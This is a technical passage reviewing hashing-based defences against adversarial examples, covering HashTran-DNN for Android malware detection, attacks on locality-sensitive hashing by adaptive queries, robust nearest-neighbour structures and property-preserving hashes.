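Random feature nullification, an earlier defence, sets randomly chosen features to 0, here about 30 percent of them, during both training and testing. Adversarial training, for which the researchers used JSMA with a budget of 10, performed better than every version of HashTran-DNN against the three gradient attacks but worse than both autoencoder versions against mimicry. A practical advantage of HashTran-DNN is that the defender needs no adversarial apps for training.

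These attacks took all their gradients from the unhashed surrogate, so gradient masking cannot explain the high figures for LNH. The figures are high because most inputs made to fool an ordinary network do not fool one that takes tree leaves as input.

These results somewhat overstate the defence's robustness, for two reasons. LNH with the autoencoder catches 86.4 percent of the unaltered malware in the test set but 95 to 97 percent of the apps altered by the gradient attacks. Some of this gap must come from the choice of apps. The surrogate already recognised all 500, which makes them easier than average, and Li and colleagues do not report how many of the 496 each hashed network recognised before the attack. They also chose $m$ and $\lambda$ by comparing accuracy on the same 496 altered apps that appear in the final results.

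The table also reports each attack separately, whereas a real attacker can try several and use whichever works. With 10 additions, the three gradient attacks beat LNH with the autoencoder on 3.0, 4.8 and 2.8 percent of the apps. An attacker with all three would succeed on 10.7 percent if these were always different apps, and on 4.8 percent if they overlapped as much as possible. The upper bound on robust accuracy for these apps is therefore between 89 and 95 percent, and an attack designed for this defence could lower it.

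### Unchanged rows do not predict accuracy

Theorem 1 can be checked against these results. Suppose bit sampling uses $K = 128$ and $L = 256$, and the attacker changes 10 of the 13,596 features. Each sampled coordinate stays the same with probability $1 - 10/13{,}596 = 0.99926$. All 128 coordinates in a row stay the same with probability $0.99926^{128} = 0.91$, so about 233 of the 256 rows are unchanged on average.

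For LNH with $K = 32$, $L = 64$ and $m = 116$, a row stays the same under the formula only if all $32 \times 116 = 3{,}712$ sampled bits behind it do. The probability of that is 0.065, which leaves about 4 of the 64 rows unchanged. LNH keeps 7 percent of its rows, compared with 91 percent for LSH. Without the autoencoder, however, the LNH network recognised 94 percent of the apps altered by JSMA, while the LSH network recognised 64 percent.

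The formula gives too low a count for trees, because a tree doesn't use most of its 116 bits. If we count only the 7 bits each tree tests, a row depends on 224 bits and about 54 of the 64 rows survive. That count is still too low, because an app's leaf depends only on the three bits tested along its path. A row then depends on 96 bits, and about 60 rows survive. Both figures assume that the trees are no more likely to test the attacker's features than any others. That is doubtful, because a tree tests the bits that best separate malware from benign apps, and an attacker would want to change those features too. The true average could be anywhere from 4 rows to about 60, or higher if the trees happen not to test the attacker's features.

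Whichever figure is right, the theorem's quantity doesn't track accuracy. Li and colleagues also varied $m$ while keeping $K = 32$ and $L = 64$, and their results show the mismatch clearly. The second column below gives the value of Theorem 1's formula for 10 changed features, and the others give accuracy in percent without the autoencoder.

| $m$ | Unchanged rows out of 64, by the formula | JSMA | GD-KDE | CW |
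|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 45 | 68.6 | 81.7 | 84.2 |
| 30 | 32 | 71.8 | 92.5 | 91.3 |
| 60 | 16 | 90.4 | 92.9 | 91.9 |
| 100 | 6 | 94.0 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| 116 | 4 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 95.1 |

Accuracy rises under all three attacks as the formula's guarantee shrinks from 45 rows to 4. With more bits to choose from, each tree can make better splits, and the quality of those splits may matter more than the number of bits available. The researchers attribute LNH's advantage over LSH to LNH treating features more equally, but they did not test this explanation separately.

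### Bit sampling mostly copies the input

The weak result for LSH is easier to explain, because the hashing layer keeps most of the input. With $K = 128$ and $L = 256$, it draws 32,768 coordinates from only 13,596 features, so the matrix contains about 91 percent of the features, most of them more than once. About 9 of every 10 features that an attacker adds therefore reach the network. The defended network is close to the undefended one with its inputs repeated and rearranged, so it is unsurprising that attacks made on an ordinary surrogate carry over to it.

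The results for other values of $K$ and $L$ fit this account fairly well. The second and third columns of the table below follow from the random draw. The rest are accuracies in percent without the autoencoder, again with 10 added features.

| $K$, $L$ | Share of features in the matrix | Share of rows unchanged | Unaltered test apps | JSMA | GD-KDE | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32, 64 | 14% | 98% | 88.3 | 75.9 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
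| 32, 128 | 26% | 98% | 91.1 | 86.0 | 81.1 | 70.6 |
| 64, 128 | 45% | 95% | 91.8 | 71.9 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| 128, 128 | 70% | 91% | 92.2 | 64.5 | 73.0 | 68.8 |
| 128, 256 | 91% | 91% | 92.1 | 64.1 | 60.7 | 71.2 |
| 256, 256 | 99% | 83% | 92.6 | 66.0 | 59.4 | 65.5 |
| No hashing | 100% | – | 92.5 | 58.4 | 51.1 | 57.3 |

The smallest matrix does worse than the next one up, perhaps because it already performs poorly on ordinary apps. But from 26 percent of the features upwards, accuracy under JSMA and GD-KDE falls unevenly towards the level of the undefended network as the network reads more of them. Bit sampling seems to protect the network largely by leaving some features unread. The survey *Arms Race* finds that knowing the defender's feature set is critical to the success of transfer attacks, and suggests keeping that set secret, for example by randomising it. A matrix that contains nine-tenths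 of the features keeps very little secret, and a smaller one protects the network only while the attacker does not know which features it contains.

### How much the autoencoder contributes

For the LSH network, most of the improvement comes from the autoencoder. With a budget of 10, hashing alone adds 6 to 14 percentage points over the undefended network under the three gradient attacks, and the autoencoder adds another 21 to 30. Under mimicry, the autoencoder raises accuracy from 53 to 88 percent. LNH depends on it much less against the gradient attacks, but gains 19 points from it under mimicry.

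Li and colleagues also attached an autoencoder to an ordinary network without hashing. The combined model's accuracy dropped substantially when the three gradient attacks added 30 features, and recovered when they added more. Li and colleagues concluded that hashing helps against small changes, while the autoencoder filters out large ones that move an app far from the training data.

The filter probably also explains why LSH with the autoencoder scored higher under JSMA when the attack could add more features: 94 percent against 10 additions and 100 percent against 20 or 30. Robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, since an attacker who may add 30 features can stop after 10, so the increase suggests a problem with the attack. JSMA's search did not account for the filter, so it kept adding features even though they made its apps easier to reject.

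*Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* concludes that defences that reject outliers work against black-box and grey-box attacks but not against white-box ones. A white-box attacker can compute the reconstruction error and keep it below the threshold while searching for an adversarial example. This weakness is especially serious for LSH, which offers little other protection once the filter fails.

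### No test against an attacker who knows the hash

Li and colleagues write in their study's limitations that "future research needs to investigate more rigorous white-box attacks". Nobody appears to have published such an attack, or any other adaptive attack, on HashTran-DNN since then. HashTran-DNN is also missing from the table of defences in the *Arms Race* survey.

A few months later, the same research group (Li, Li and colleagues, 2018) changed its standard, arguing in *Enhancing Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware Samples* that defenders should test against the best possible white-box attack. A white-box attacker could choose any perturbation that a grey-box attacker with the same budget finds using a surrogate, so the best white-box attack raises the classifier's loss at least as much. By this standard, the HashTran-DNN experiments give only a loose upper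 bound on robust accuracy.

That paper cites the hash transformation as related work but replaces it with binarisation, which rounds each feature to 0 or 1. Its successor, *A Framework for Enhancing Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Malware* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), applied the new standard. It combined adversarial training, denoising autoencoders and an ensemble of networks, and tested the result on DREBIN apps. Accuracy averaged 98.5 percent over 11 grey-box attacks and 89.1 percent over 9 white-box attacks. In a public competition where neither attackers nor defenders knew the other side's methods, the framework labelled 76.0 percent of the adversarial examples correctly.

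That comparison did not include HashTran-DNN, so the size of these gaps can't be assumed to apply to it. But the experiments show that a defence's success can depend heavily on what the attacker knows. Adversarial training on its own made the network much more robust against several grey-box attacks, but it did not stop three white-box attacks that use gradients to choose features one at a time. Bit sampling does not block gradients, so it leaves a classifier exposed to attacks of this kind.

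Even a grey-box attacker, who already has the training data and the feature list, could do more than the one in the 2018 experiments. If the attacker also learned that the defender uses LNH, they could draw their own random coordinates, train 2,048 trees and a network on top, and look for changes that fool this hashed surrogate. Gradients would be useless inside the trees, but there are other ways to attack trees. Such a test would show whether LNH resists transfer in general or only transfer from networks very different from it. Without it, the 94 percent that LNH achieved under JSMA can't be taken as a measure of how well hashing works against an informed attacker.

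### Related defences from 2016 and 2023

Two years before HashTran-DNN, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Using Non-invertible Data Transformations to Build Adversarial-Robust Neural Networks*, also put a transformation in front of a network. Their aim was to stop gradients from reaching the input, and they looked for transformations that an attacker could not undo. They tried two on the MNIST digits:

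- The *designed linear mapping* (DLM) reduces the 784 pixels to 100 numbers. Some come from principal component analysis, a standard way of keeping the directions in which the data vary most. The others come from a matrix with highly correlated columns, which makes it hard to reconstruct the image, and the mapping adds random noise to the result.
- *DrLIM* is a convolutional neural network that other researchers had developed earlier. It learns to place digits of the same class close together and digits of different classes far apart. It therefore resembles learned hashing, except that its output consists of 30 real numbers instead of buckets.

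In the main experiment, the attacker made adversarial inputs using an ordinary network and transferred them to the networks being tested. They raised the error rate of an undefended network to 89.8 percent. The rate was 26.1 percent with DLM in its best setting, 25.1 percent with adversarial training and 13.8 percent with DrLIM, although the DrLIM task was easier because it used only five of the ten digits. In a further test, the researchers made adversarial inputs in the reduced space of plain principal component analysis and converted them back into images. An undefended network misclassified most of these, while DLM's error rate ranged from 11 to 48 percent depending on its settings.

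Wang and colleagues did not attack either defence through its own transformation. They argued that a white-box attacker could find an adversarial point in the reduced space but could not turn it back into an image, and concluded that for DrLIM it is "impossible for an adversary to craft an adversarial sample". The argument fails because the attacker does not need to invert the transformation. DLM is linear, so the attacker can use the chain rule to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, as with bit sampling. DrLIM is a neural network, so backpropagation works through it too. Ordinary image classifiers cannot be inverted either, since many images lead to the same output, and gradient attacks defeat them easily.

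The researchers raised much the same objection to an earlier defence that put an autoencoder in front of a classifier, pointing out that an attacker can treat the pair as one deeper network. They ran only transfer tests on their own defences, although their results showed how misleading such tests can be. Their adversarially trained network had an error rate of 25 percent on inputs made to fool an ordinary network, and 78 percent on inputs made to fool it directly.

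*Defending against adversarial examples using perceptual image hashing* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint of an image designed to stay the same, or nearly the same, when the image changes in ways that people hardly notice. Like a learned hash, it is usually a fixed function, so it has no associated collision probability. A separate processing network combines the image's hash with parameters of the classifier, so the hash influences the output. Because the classifier does not read the hash alone, a change to the image that leaves the hash unaltered can still alter the label.

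Wu and colleagues protected ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They report a significant improvement in accuracy against "several common white-box attacks and black-box attacks". However, an attack with access to every weight is not necessarily adaptive. Unless the attacker replaces the hash with a smooth substitute, a standard gradient attack does not account for it.

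## Random hashes against inputs chosen by an attacker

The argument for hashing assumes that a small change to an input rarely alters its hash. This is true if both versions of the input are fixed before the hash function is drawn at random, but an attacker can choose the altered version afterwards. HashTran-DNN, for example, draws its coordinates before training and keeps them, so any app altered to evade it is altered after the draw.

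### The order of choice

Let $x$ be an input and $r$ the perturbation budget. LSH gives the guarantee

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le r: \quad \Pr_h\left[h(x') = h(x)\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

To withstand an attacker who knows the hash, a defence needs

$$\Pr_h\left[h(x') = h(x) \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } d(x,x') \le r\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The second guarantee moves "for every" inside the probability. Under the first, each $x'$ may have a different small set of draws for which the hash fails, whereas the second requires a single draw to work for all $x'$ at once. In bit sampling, $h$ returns one of $n$ coordinates at random. If the attacker may flip one bit, the first probability is $1 - 1/n$, but the second is 0 because the attacker can always flip the coordinate that $h$ returns.

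The first guarantee implies that the chance of at least one $x'$ changing the hash is at most $\delta$ times the number of possible $x'$. That number is usually too large for the bound to be useful. With 20 additions to an app in the DREBIN collection, there are about $2 \times 10^{96}$ possible altered apps.

HashTran-DNN's bit-sampling layer has the same problem. In the smallest version that Li and colleagues tested, the hash matrix has 64 rows of 32 coordinates, or 2,048 draws from 13,596 features. If an attacker changes ten features without knowing which ones were drawn, about 1.5 of the 64 rows change on average. But by chance, about 140 features are drawn at least twice, and about seven of these are drawn three times or more. An attacker who knows which features were drawn can alter more than 20 rows by adding ten of these repeated features. The theorem about the average number of unchanged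 rows is still correct, but it doesn't apply to an attacker with this knowledge.

### An example with 64 hyperplanes

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values between 0 and 1. Its $\ell_2$ norm is typically about 30. Suppose a defender hashes it with 64 random hyperplanes and an attacker can change it by at most 0.5 in $\ell_2$ norm. Spread evenly, a change of 0.5 alters each value by 0.009, or about two steps in an 8-bit image file.

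A perturbation in a random direction is almost at right angles to the image, so it turns the image vector by about $0.5/30 = 0.0167$ radians. Each hyperplane separates the original and perturbed images with probability $0.0167/\pi = 0.0053$, so an average of $64 \times 0.0053 = 0.34$ bits flip. All 64 bits stay the same in 71 percent of draws of the hyperplanes. These figures hold for any perturbation that turns the image vector by the same angle, however cleverly designed, as long as the attacker chooses it before the hyperplanes are drawn.

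Now suppose the attacker knows the hyperplanes. Let $u_i$ be the unit vector perpendicular to hyperplane $i$. The image's distance from that hyperplane is $|u_i \cdot x|$. Since $u_i$ points in a random direction, $u_i \cdot x$ is approximately Gaussian, with standard deviation $30/\sqrt{3072} = 0.54$. A typical hyperplane is therefore about half a unit away, but a few of the 64 are much closer. Near zero, there are about 94 hyperplanes per unit of distance, so the closest is about 0.0106 away and the $j$-th closest is about $0.0106\,j$ away.

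To flip the bit of the $j$-th hyperplane, the attacker moves the image $0.0106\,j$ along its $u$. To flip the $k$ nearest bits, they add up $k$ such moves. In 3,072 dimensions two random directions are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{3072} = 0.018$, so the moves hardly interfere with one another. By Pythagoras the total length is about

$$0.0106\,\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + k^2},$$

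which for $k = 18$ comes to 0.49. The attacker can flip roughly 18 bits with a budget that flips 0.34 on average in a random direction. The table gives a few other cases. Its last two rows allow for the wider gaps between the more distant hyperplanes.

| Bits the attacker flips | Length of the chosen perturbation | Average flips from a random perturbation of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
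| 5 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 18 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 32 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 64 | 4.3 | 2.9 |

A random perturbation does so little because it spreads its length over 3,072 directions and moves the image only about $0.5/\sqrt{3072} = 0.009$ towards or away from any given hyperplane. More pixels therefore help the attacker. For $m$ hyperplanes, an image of norm $R$ and a budget of $\varepsilon$, the same calculation gives

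$$k \approx \left(\frac{6\,n\,m^2 \varepsilon^2}{\pi R^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

as long as $k$ is well below $m$, while the average for a random perturbation is $m\varepsilon/(\pi R)$, which does not depend on $n$. On a photograph with 150,528 values and the same ratio of budget to norm, a chosen perturbation can flip about 60 of the 64 bits. The random average is still 0.34.

This undermines the weaker version of the argument for hashing, in which the classifier only has to tolerate a few flipped bits. In the earlier example with 256 hyperplanes and a turn of 5 degrees, tolerating 15 flipped bits was nearly always enough. If the attacker knows the hyperplanes and the input has 3,072 values, the same turn can flip more than half of the 256 bits. Whether this changes the label depends on the classifier. A designer who wants robustness has to plan for the number of bits an attacker can flip, which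 can't be estimated from the average over random draws.

Random projections have the same weakness in other uses. *Adversarially Robust Approximate Furthest Neighbor* (2026) describes an attack on a data structure that projects points onto random lines to find the stored point furthest from a query. The attacker computes the query from the projection directions to inflate some projected distances, so the structure returns a point much closer to the query than the furthest one.

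### Attacking a hash that stays secret

The calculation above assumes that the attacker has the list of hyperplanes, so a defender might try keeping it secret. Kapralov and colleagues studied whether secrecy is enough in LSH search with bit sampling. In their setting, the attacker knows the stored points and the parameters but never sees the hash functions, and can only submit queries, each of which returns either a stored point or nothing. The attacker is trying to find a false negative, a query that returns nothing although a stored point lies within distance $r$ of it.

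The structure uses the usual $L$ hashes, each of which joins $K$ sampled bits. For $N$ stored points, $L = \lambda N^\rho$, and the defender can raise $\lambda$ to make the failure probability $\delta$ exponentially smaller for a query fixed in advance. The default experiment has 1,000 stored points of 300 bits, with $r = 30$, $c = 2$ and $\lambda = 4$, which gives $K = 31$ and $L = 105$. A random query at distance 30 from a stored point shares about 4 of the 105 hashes with it, and shares none in about 1.7 percent of cases. At distance 60, it shares none in about 90 percent of cases.

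The attack starts from an isolated stored point $z$, with every other stored point at least $2cr$ away. A query within $cr$ of $z$ can then get only two answers. It gets $z$ if at least one hash puts the query and $z$ in the same bucket, and nothing otherwise. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Pick a random query $q$ at distance $r - t$ from $z$, where $t = 2e^2(\lambda+1)$. With probability at least one half, at most $t$ hashes put $q$ and $z$ in the same bucket.
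2. Starting from $q$, flip random bits among those that still agree with $z$, until the result is at distance $cr$. This distant point very probably shares no hash with $z$, so its query gets no answer.
3. Somewhere on the path from $q$ to the distant point, flipping a single bit changed the answer from $z$ to nothing. Find that bit.
4. Flip that bit, and no other, in $q$ itself.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the query $q$ gets no answer.

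Flipping the bit from step 3 in $q$ removes at least one hash that $q$ shares with $z$. Just before that bit flipped on the path, at least one hash still matched $z$, and just afterwards none did, so every hash that still matched must read that bit. Those hashes also match at $q$, because the path only moves away from $z$ and cannot restore a match. There were at most $t$ shared hashes to begin with, so $t$ rounds are enough, and each round moves $q$ only one step further from $z$. The attack ends with a query within distance $r$ of $z$ that shares no hash with it.

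The attacker could find the decisive bit by trying every point on the path, which takes up to about $cr$ queries per round. Binary search is much faster. The attacker queries the midpoint of the path, keeps the half on which the answer changes, and continues until two neighbouring points remain. This takes about $\log_2(cr)$ queries per round, and the whole attack takes

$$O\left(\log(cr) \cdot \log(1/\delta)\right)$$

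queries. An attacker who tries random queries needs at least on the order of $1/\delta$. In the default experiment, random search would need roughly 60 tries at $\lambda = 4$ but about 25,000 at $\lambda = 10$, while the number of queries in the attack grows only in proportion to $\lambda$.

The proof reverses the usual analysis of LSH by fixing the hash functions and treating the query points as random, so it covers an attacker who arrives after the functions are drawn. Keeping the functions secret does not work because each answer reveals a little about which bits they read, and the functions do not change between queries.

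### Conditions and experiments

The theorem guarantees success with probability at least $1/4 - 1/N$, under conditions that hold only for very large data sets. Apart from the isolated point, it requires

$$28 \ln^3 N \le r \le \frac{n}{28 \ln N}, \qquad \lambda + 1 \le \frac{1}{8e^2} \min\left\{\frac{r}{\ln N},\, N^{1/8}\right\},$$

and an approximation factor $c$ between $1 + (80 + 16\ln(\lambda+1))/\ln N$ and $\ln N$. Already at $\lambda = 1$, the term $N^{1/8}$ calls for about $4 \times 10^{16}$ stored points, and the bounds on $r$ then call for vectors of more than a billion bits. The theorem is thus informative about how the cost of the attack grows, but evidence about real systems has to come from experiments. The isolated point is a milder condition. In uniformly random data with $n \ge 48 \ln N$, all pairs of points are at least $n/4$ apart with probability at least $1 - 1/N$, so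 every point is isolated if $2cr < n/4$.

Kapralov and colleagues ran the attack well outside these conditions, with 1,000 runs for each setting. It worked better when it started from $z$ itself than from a random point some distance away. The number of stored points made little difference. The attack succeeded less often when $r$ was small or $\lambda$ was large, because the attacker then has too few flips to remove all the shared hashes.

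They also tested the attack on synthetic data sets and three real ones: MNIST digits with each pixel recorded as blank or not, visits to pages of Microsoft's website, and descriptions of mushrooms. They set $r$ to 15 percent of the number of bits. On most of the data sets, they could reliably find an unanswered query only at distances well above $r$, where the structure is not guaranteed to answer. Real points are sparser than uniformly random ones and lie closer together, so no point is as isolated as the theorem requires. The attack therefore shows that a secret, fixed hash can fail quickly against adaptive queries, but not that every LSH index in use fails.

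The result also does not cover a neural network that takes hashes as input. Kapralov and colleagues mention a more similar system, a classifier that stores its training set in an LSH structure and returns the label of whichever near point it finds. Against that classifier, the attack produces an input that is close to a training example but for which the search returns nothing. A network such as HashTran-DNN also uses a fixed hash and gives answers that depend on it, but its labels may reveal more or less about the hash than a search structure's answers do.

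### More hashes, and searches that never miss

The simplest response is to raise $\lambda$. In the experiments, the attack stopped working at fairly modest values, which the researchers suggest might be enough to stop this particular attack. With enough hashes, there are no false negatives left to find. There are $2^n$ possible $n$-bit queries, so if the failure probability for each fixed query is far below $2^{-n}$, the structure probably answers all of them correctly. The failure probability falls exponentially in $\lambda$, so a $\lambda$ proportional to $n$ is enough.

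*Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Andoni, Haris and colleagues, 2026) gives a structure of this kind. For Hamming distance, it answers every possible query correctly with probability at least 0.99, and uses about $n$ times as much space as ordinary LSH. The query time barely increases, because each search samples only some of the stored hashes. The extra space is practical for vectors of 300 bits, but hardly for DREBIN's 545,333.

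This remedy does not help a classifier that uses all the hashes, because a larger $L$ also gives it more hashes that the attacker has changed.

Other researchers have built LSH structures, known as Las Vegas structures, that always find a close point if there is one. Randomness affects only how long the search takes. The best of these structures match ordinary LSH in average query time and space. But the bound on query time again assumes queries chosen independently of the hash, so an attacker might still find queries that make the search very slow.

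### Hiding the randomness

The attack on a secret hash works because answers leak information about the hash. If a defender built a new structure for every query, an answer would reveal nothing about the next structure, but $T$ queries would need $T$ structures. The defender of a classifier has a similar choice, and can draw fresh hashes for each input and take a vote over the resulting labels. For search, researchers have looked for methods that use fewer resources than $T$ structures.

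One approach uses differential privacy, a method for publishing statistics about a group without revealing any one person's record. Here the records are the random draws used to build many copies of a data structure. For each query, the system uses a few copies and combines their answers, adding noise so that no single copy has much influence on the result. When the answer is a number, about $\sqrt{T}$ copies are enough for $T$ adaptive queries, or roughly a thousand copies for a million queries.

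Search is harder because the system has to return a stored point, and adding noise to the point would make it useless. Feng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *On Differential Privacy for Adaptively Solving Search Problems via Sketching*, solve this for sparse data. If no query has more than $s$ stored points within distance $cr$, about $s\sqrt{T}$ copies are enough, and each query takes about $s$ times as long. They state that the method withstands the attack by Kapralov and colleagues when the data is this sparse.

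Andoni and colleagues let the attacker choose the stored points as well, so they cannot assume sparse data. They offer three methods for an attacker who knows the code but not the random draw:

- **Fair answers.** The structure returns a uniformly random point from all the valid near neighbours. The probability of each answer then depends on the data and the query but not on the hash, so the answers reveal little about it. This needs hardly more space than ordinary LSH. It becomes slow when a query has many more stored points within $cr$ than within $r$, and an attacker who chooses the data can arrange that.
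- **Small groups.** The defender splits the data into groups of roughly $\sqrt{N}$ points and asks of each group only whether it contains a close point. The answer is yes or no, so differential privacy can protect it. The system then searches one of the groups that answered yes from end to end, and this alone takes about $\sqrt{N}$ steps.
- **Rings.** The defender divides the zone between $r$ and $cr$ into concentric rings. The number of points cannot jump sharply in all of them, so fair answers are fast in at least one ring. Differential privacy hides how the system picks it.

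For Hamming distance with $c = 16$, query time grows as $N^{0.03}$ for ordinary LSH, $N^{0.51}$ for the method with groups and $N^{0.33}$ for the method with rings. For a million points, ignoring smaller factors, these are about 1.6, 1,100 and 100 steps. The two slower methods also need a number of copies that grows with $\sqrt{T}$.

*Adversarially Robust Approximate Furthest Neighbor* points out that all the methods that hide their randomness fail if it leaks. It proposes a structure that is correct on all queries at once, so an attacker who sees the random draw still cannot find a query that it answers incorrectly. Of the near-neighbour methods, only the one that uses $n$ times the space offers this guarantee. The table compares the options, again without the smaller factors.

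| Method | Space compared with ordinary LSH | If the attacker sees the hash functions | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on every query | $n$ times | still correct | space, when vectors are long |
| Las Vegas structures | about the same | still correct | an attacker may slow the search down |
| Differential privacy (Feng and colleagues) | $s\sqrt{T}$ times | no guarantee | needs sparse data |
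| Fair answers (Andoni and colleagues) | about the same | no guarantee | slow when the zone between $r$ and $cr$ is crowded |
| Rings (Andoni and colleagues) | more than $\sqrt{T}$ times | no guarantee | slower search than ordinary LSH |

Kapralov and colleagues tested simplified versions of two such defences with limited memory. The first keeps many copies and uses a few chosen at random to answer each query. It did better than plain LSH with the same number of hash functions, and often better than plain LSH with more. When the attacker found an unanswered query, it was usually answered on at least some repeats. The second, based on differential privacy, leaked less information about the hashes but left more queries unanswered than plain LSH did, because its noise sometimes outweighed the votes of copies that had found a point.

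### Hashes that withstand an attacker who knows them

Cryptographers have included the attacker in the definition of the hash. *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions* (Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) starts from a yes-or-no property $P$ of two inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$, such as whether they differ in fewer than $t$ bits. A property-preserving hash comes with a second algorithm, Eval, that computes $P(x_0, x_1)$ from the two hashes alone. LSH search does something similar, but its Eval only checks whether the two hashes are equal.

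The robust version of the definition puts the steps in the order that an attack would follow. The defender draws $h$, the attacker $A$ studies $h$ and outputs two inputs, and Eval has to be right about them:

$$\Pr\left[\,h \text{ drawn at random};\ (x_0, x_1) = A(h)\ :\ \mathrm{Eval}(h(x_0), h(x_1)) \ne P(x_0, x_1)\,\right] \approx 0.$$

This must hold for every attacker with realistic computing power. Boyle and colleagues showed that the limit on computing power is necessary. The reason is simple when the distance threshold is exact. A hash shorter than its input must give some two inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$ the same value. Some third input $y$ is within the threshold of $x_0$ but not of $x_1$. Eval receives the same pair of hashes whether $y$ is compared with $x_0$ or with $x_1$, so it is wrong in one of the two cases. Because such bad pairs exist, a designer can at most make them infeasible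 to find.

Boyle and colleagues built hashes that separate very close inputs from very distant ones but promise nothing about the distances in between. *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More* (2021) closed this gap with an exact threshold, at the price of a new and little-studied hardness assumption. Fleischhacker, Larsen and Simkin (2021), in *Property-Preserving Hash Functions from Standard Assumptions*, then replaced the assumption with a standard one about lattices. Their construction works like this:

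1. Turn the bit string into a set with one number for each position, $2i - x_i$ for bit $i$. The string 101 becomes $\{1, 4, 5\}$ and 100 becomes $\{1, 4, 6\}$. Each differing bit puts two numbers into the difference between the sets.
2. Set up a table with several rows of $2t$ cells. In each row, a random function assigns every number in the set to a cell, and the hash adds a scrambled version of the number to that cell. The filled table is the hash.
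3. To compare two inputs, subtract one table from the other. Everything that the two sets have in common cancels.
4. Look for a cell that contains a single scrambled number, identify the number, remove it from all rows, and repeat. If this empties the table, count the numbers removed. If it gets stuck, the inputs are at least $t$ bits apart.

The researchers proved that, with overwhelming probability, the same random functions keep step 4 from getting stuck for every pair of inputs that are close enough, which is the strong form of guarantee. Some sums of scrambled numbers may look like a single scrambled number and make the count wrong, but finding such a sum would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The hash has to grow at least in proportion to $t$, so no design of this kind can compress an input to a few bits and still measure large distances.

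In *Nearly Optimal Property Preserving Hashing* (2022), Holmgren, Liu and colleagues also allowed the hashing step itself to be random, and that variant needed no hardness assumption. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) uses property-preserving hashing for Hamming distance in its language-model watermark.

### A property-preserving hash for images

Hamming distance is a poor fit for photographs because it counts a change of one brightness level as much as a change from black to white. Asghar, Zhang and Kaafar (2025), in *Property-Preserving Hashing for $\ell_1$-Distance Predicates*, built the first such hash for a form of $\ell_1$ distance. They intended it for a server that checks uploaded images against a list of flagged ones, where an attacker may slightly alter a flagged image to avoid detection.

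Let an image be a list of $n$ whole numbers $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, each from 0 to 255. The defender picks a prime $p$ larger than $n$ and gives each position its own random number $a_i$ between 1 and $p - 1$. The image becomes the polynomial

$$\sigma_x(z) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - a_i z)^{x_i},$$

with all arithmetic done modulo $p$. The hash consists of the coefficients up to $z^t$, where $t$ is the distance threshold, and takes about $t \log_2 n$ bits.

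To compare two images, Eval divides one polynomial by the other. Suppose $x = (5, 2, 7)$ and $y = (6, 2, 5)$. Then

$$\frac{\sigma_y(z)}{\sigma_x(z)} = \frac{1 - a_1 z}{(1 - a_3 z)^2},$$

because everything the images share cancels. The degree of the numerator, 1, is the total amount by which $y$ exceeds $x$. The degree of the denominator, 2, is the total by which $x$ exceeds $y$. Their sum is the $\ell_1$ distance. Eval has only the first $t + 1$ coefficients, but if the two degrees add up to no more than $t$, the extended Euclidean algorithm can recover both of them. Eval accepts the pair if each total is below its own threshold, which is about $t/2$.

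This is always correct for close images. The proof covers every pair of images within the thresholds and every choice of the $a_i$, with no failure probability and no assumption about the attacker's computing power, so an altered copy can escape recognition only by exceeding a threshold. But two distant images may pass as close, with a probability of less than $2^{-51}$ for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Asghar and colleagues checked the estimate behind this figure by simulation but did not prove it. The figure also applies only to images chosen without regard to the $a_i$, so an attacker who knows the $a_i$ might be able to construct a false match.

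Providing this guarantee takes time and space. Computing a hash takes on the order of $nt^2$ steps, and comparing two hashes takes on the order of $t^2$. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels and a threshold of $t = 2{,}007$, which is 1 percent of the largest possible distance, hashing took 0.26 seconds on a laptop processor and comparing took 0.08 seconds. By the formula, the hash has about 19,300 bits, while the image has 6,272. The method compresses images only for much smaller thresholds.

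To compare two colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, the researchers split each into 1,000 blocks and compared them block by block, which took 13 seconds in total. Splitting the images also changes the guarantee, because each block has its own threshold. With their settings, the limit in each direction is about 192 brightness levels per block. If the server requires every block to match, an attacker can avoid a match by changing a single colour value by 200.

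The choice of threshold shows that $\ell_1$ distance matches what people see only loosely. Among 9,459 photographs, no two counted as close for thresholds up to 325,000. On average, a threshold of 325,000 catches images altered by PGD with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ but not with $\varepsilon = 0.2$. It also misses a photograph darkened to 75 percent of its brightness, though a standard measure of perceptual similarity rates the darkened version as almost identical to the original. Catching the darkened version would require a threshold above 1.7 million, at which nearly 2 percent of unrelated pairs may match and every comparison takes almost 30 times as long.

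### Correct distances do not make correct labels

Robust search structures and property-preserving hashes both give guarantees about distance. A robust search structure returns a stored point within $cr$ of the query, and the Eval algorithm of a property-preserving hash correctly reports whether two inputs are closer than a threshold. A classifier has to output the right label, and it can fail to do so even when the distance result is correct.

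Suppose a classifier returns the label of a nearby training example, found by a search whose guarantee holds against any attacker. The attacker moves a training image $x$ by at most $r$, and the search returns some stored image within $cr$ of the altered one. By the triangle inequality, that image lies within $(c+1)r$ of $x$. If all stored images in that range have the same label as $x$, the attack fails. If the range includes an image from another class, the search may return that image and still meet its guarantee. Robustness therefore depends on the distance between classes, which the choice of hash does not affect.

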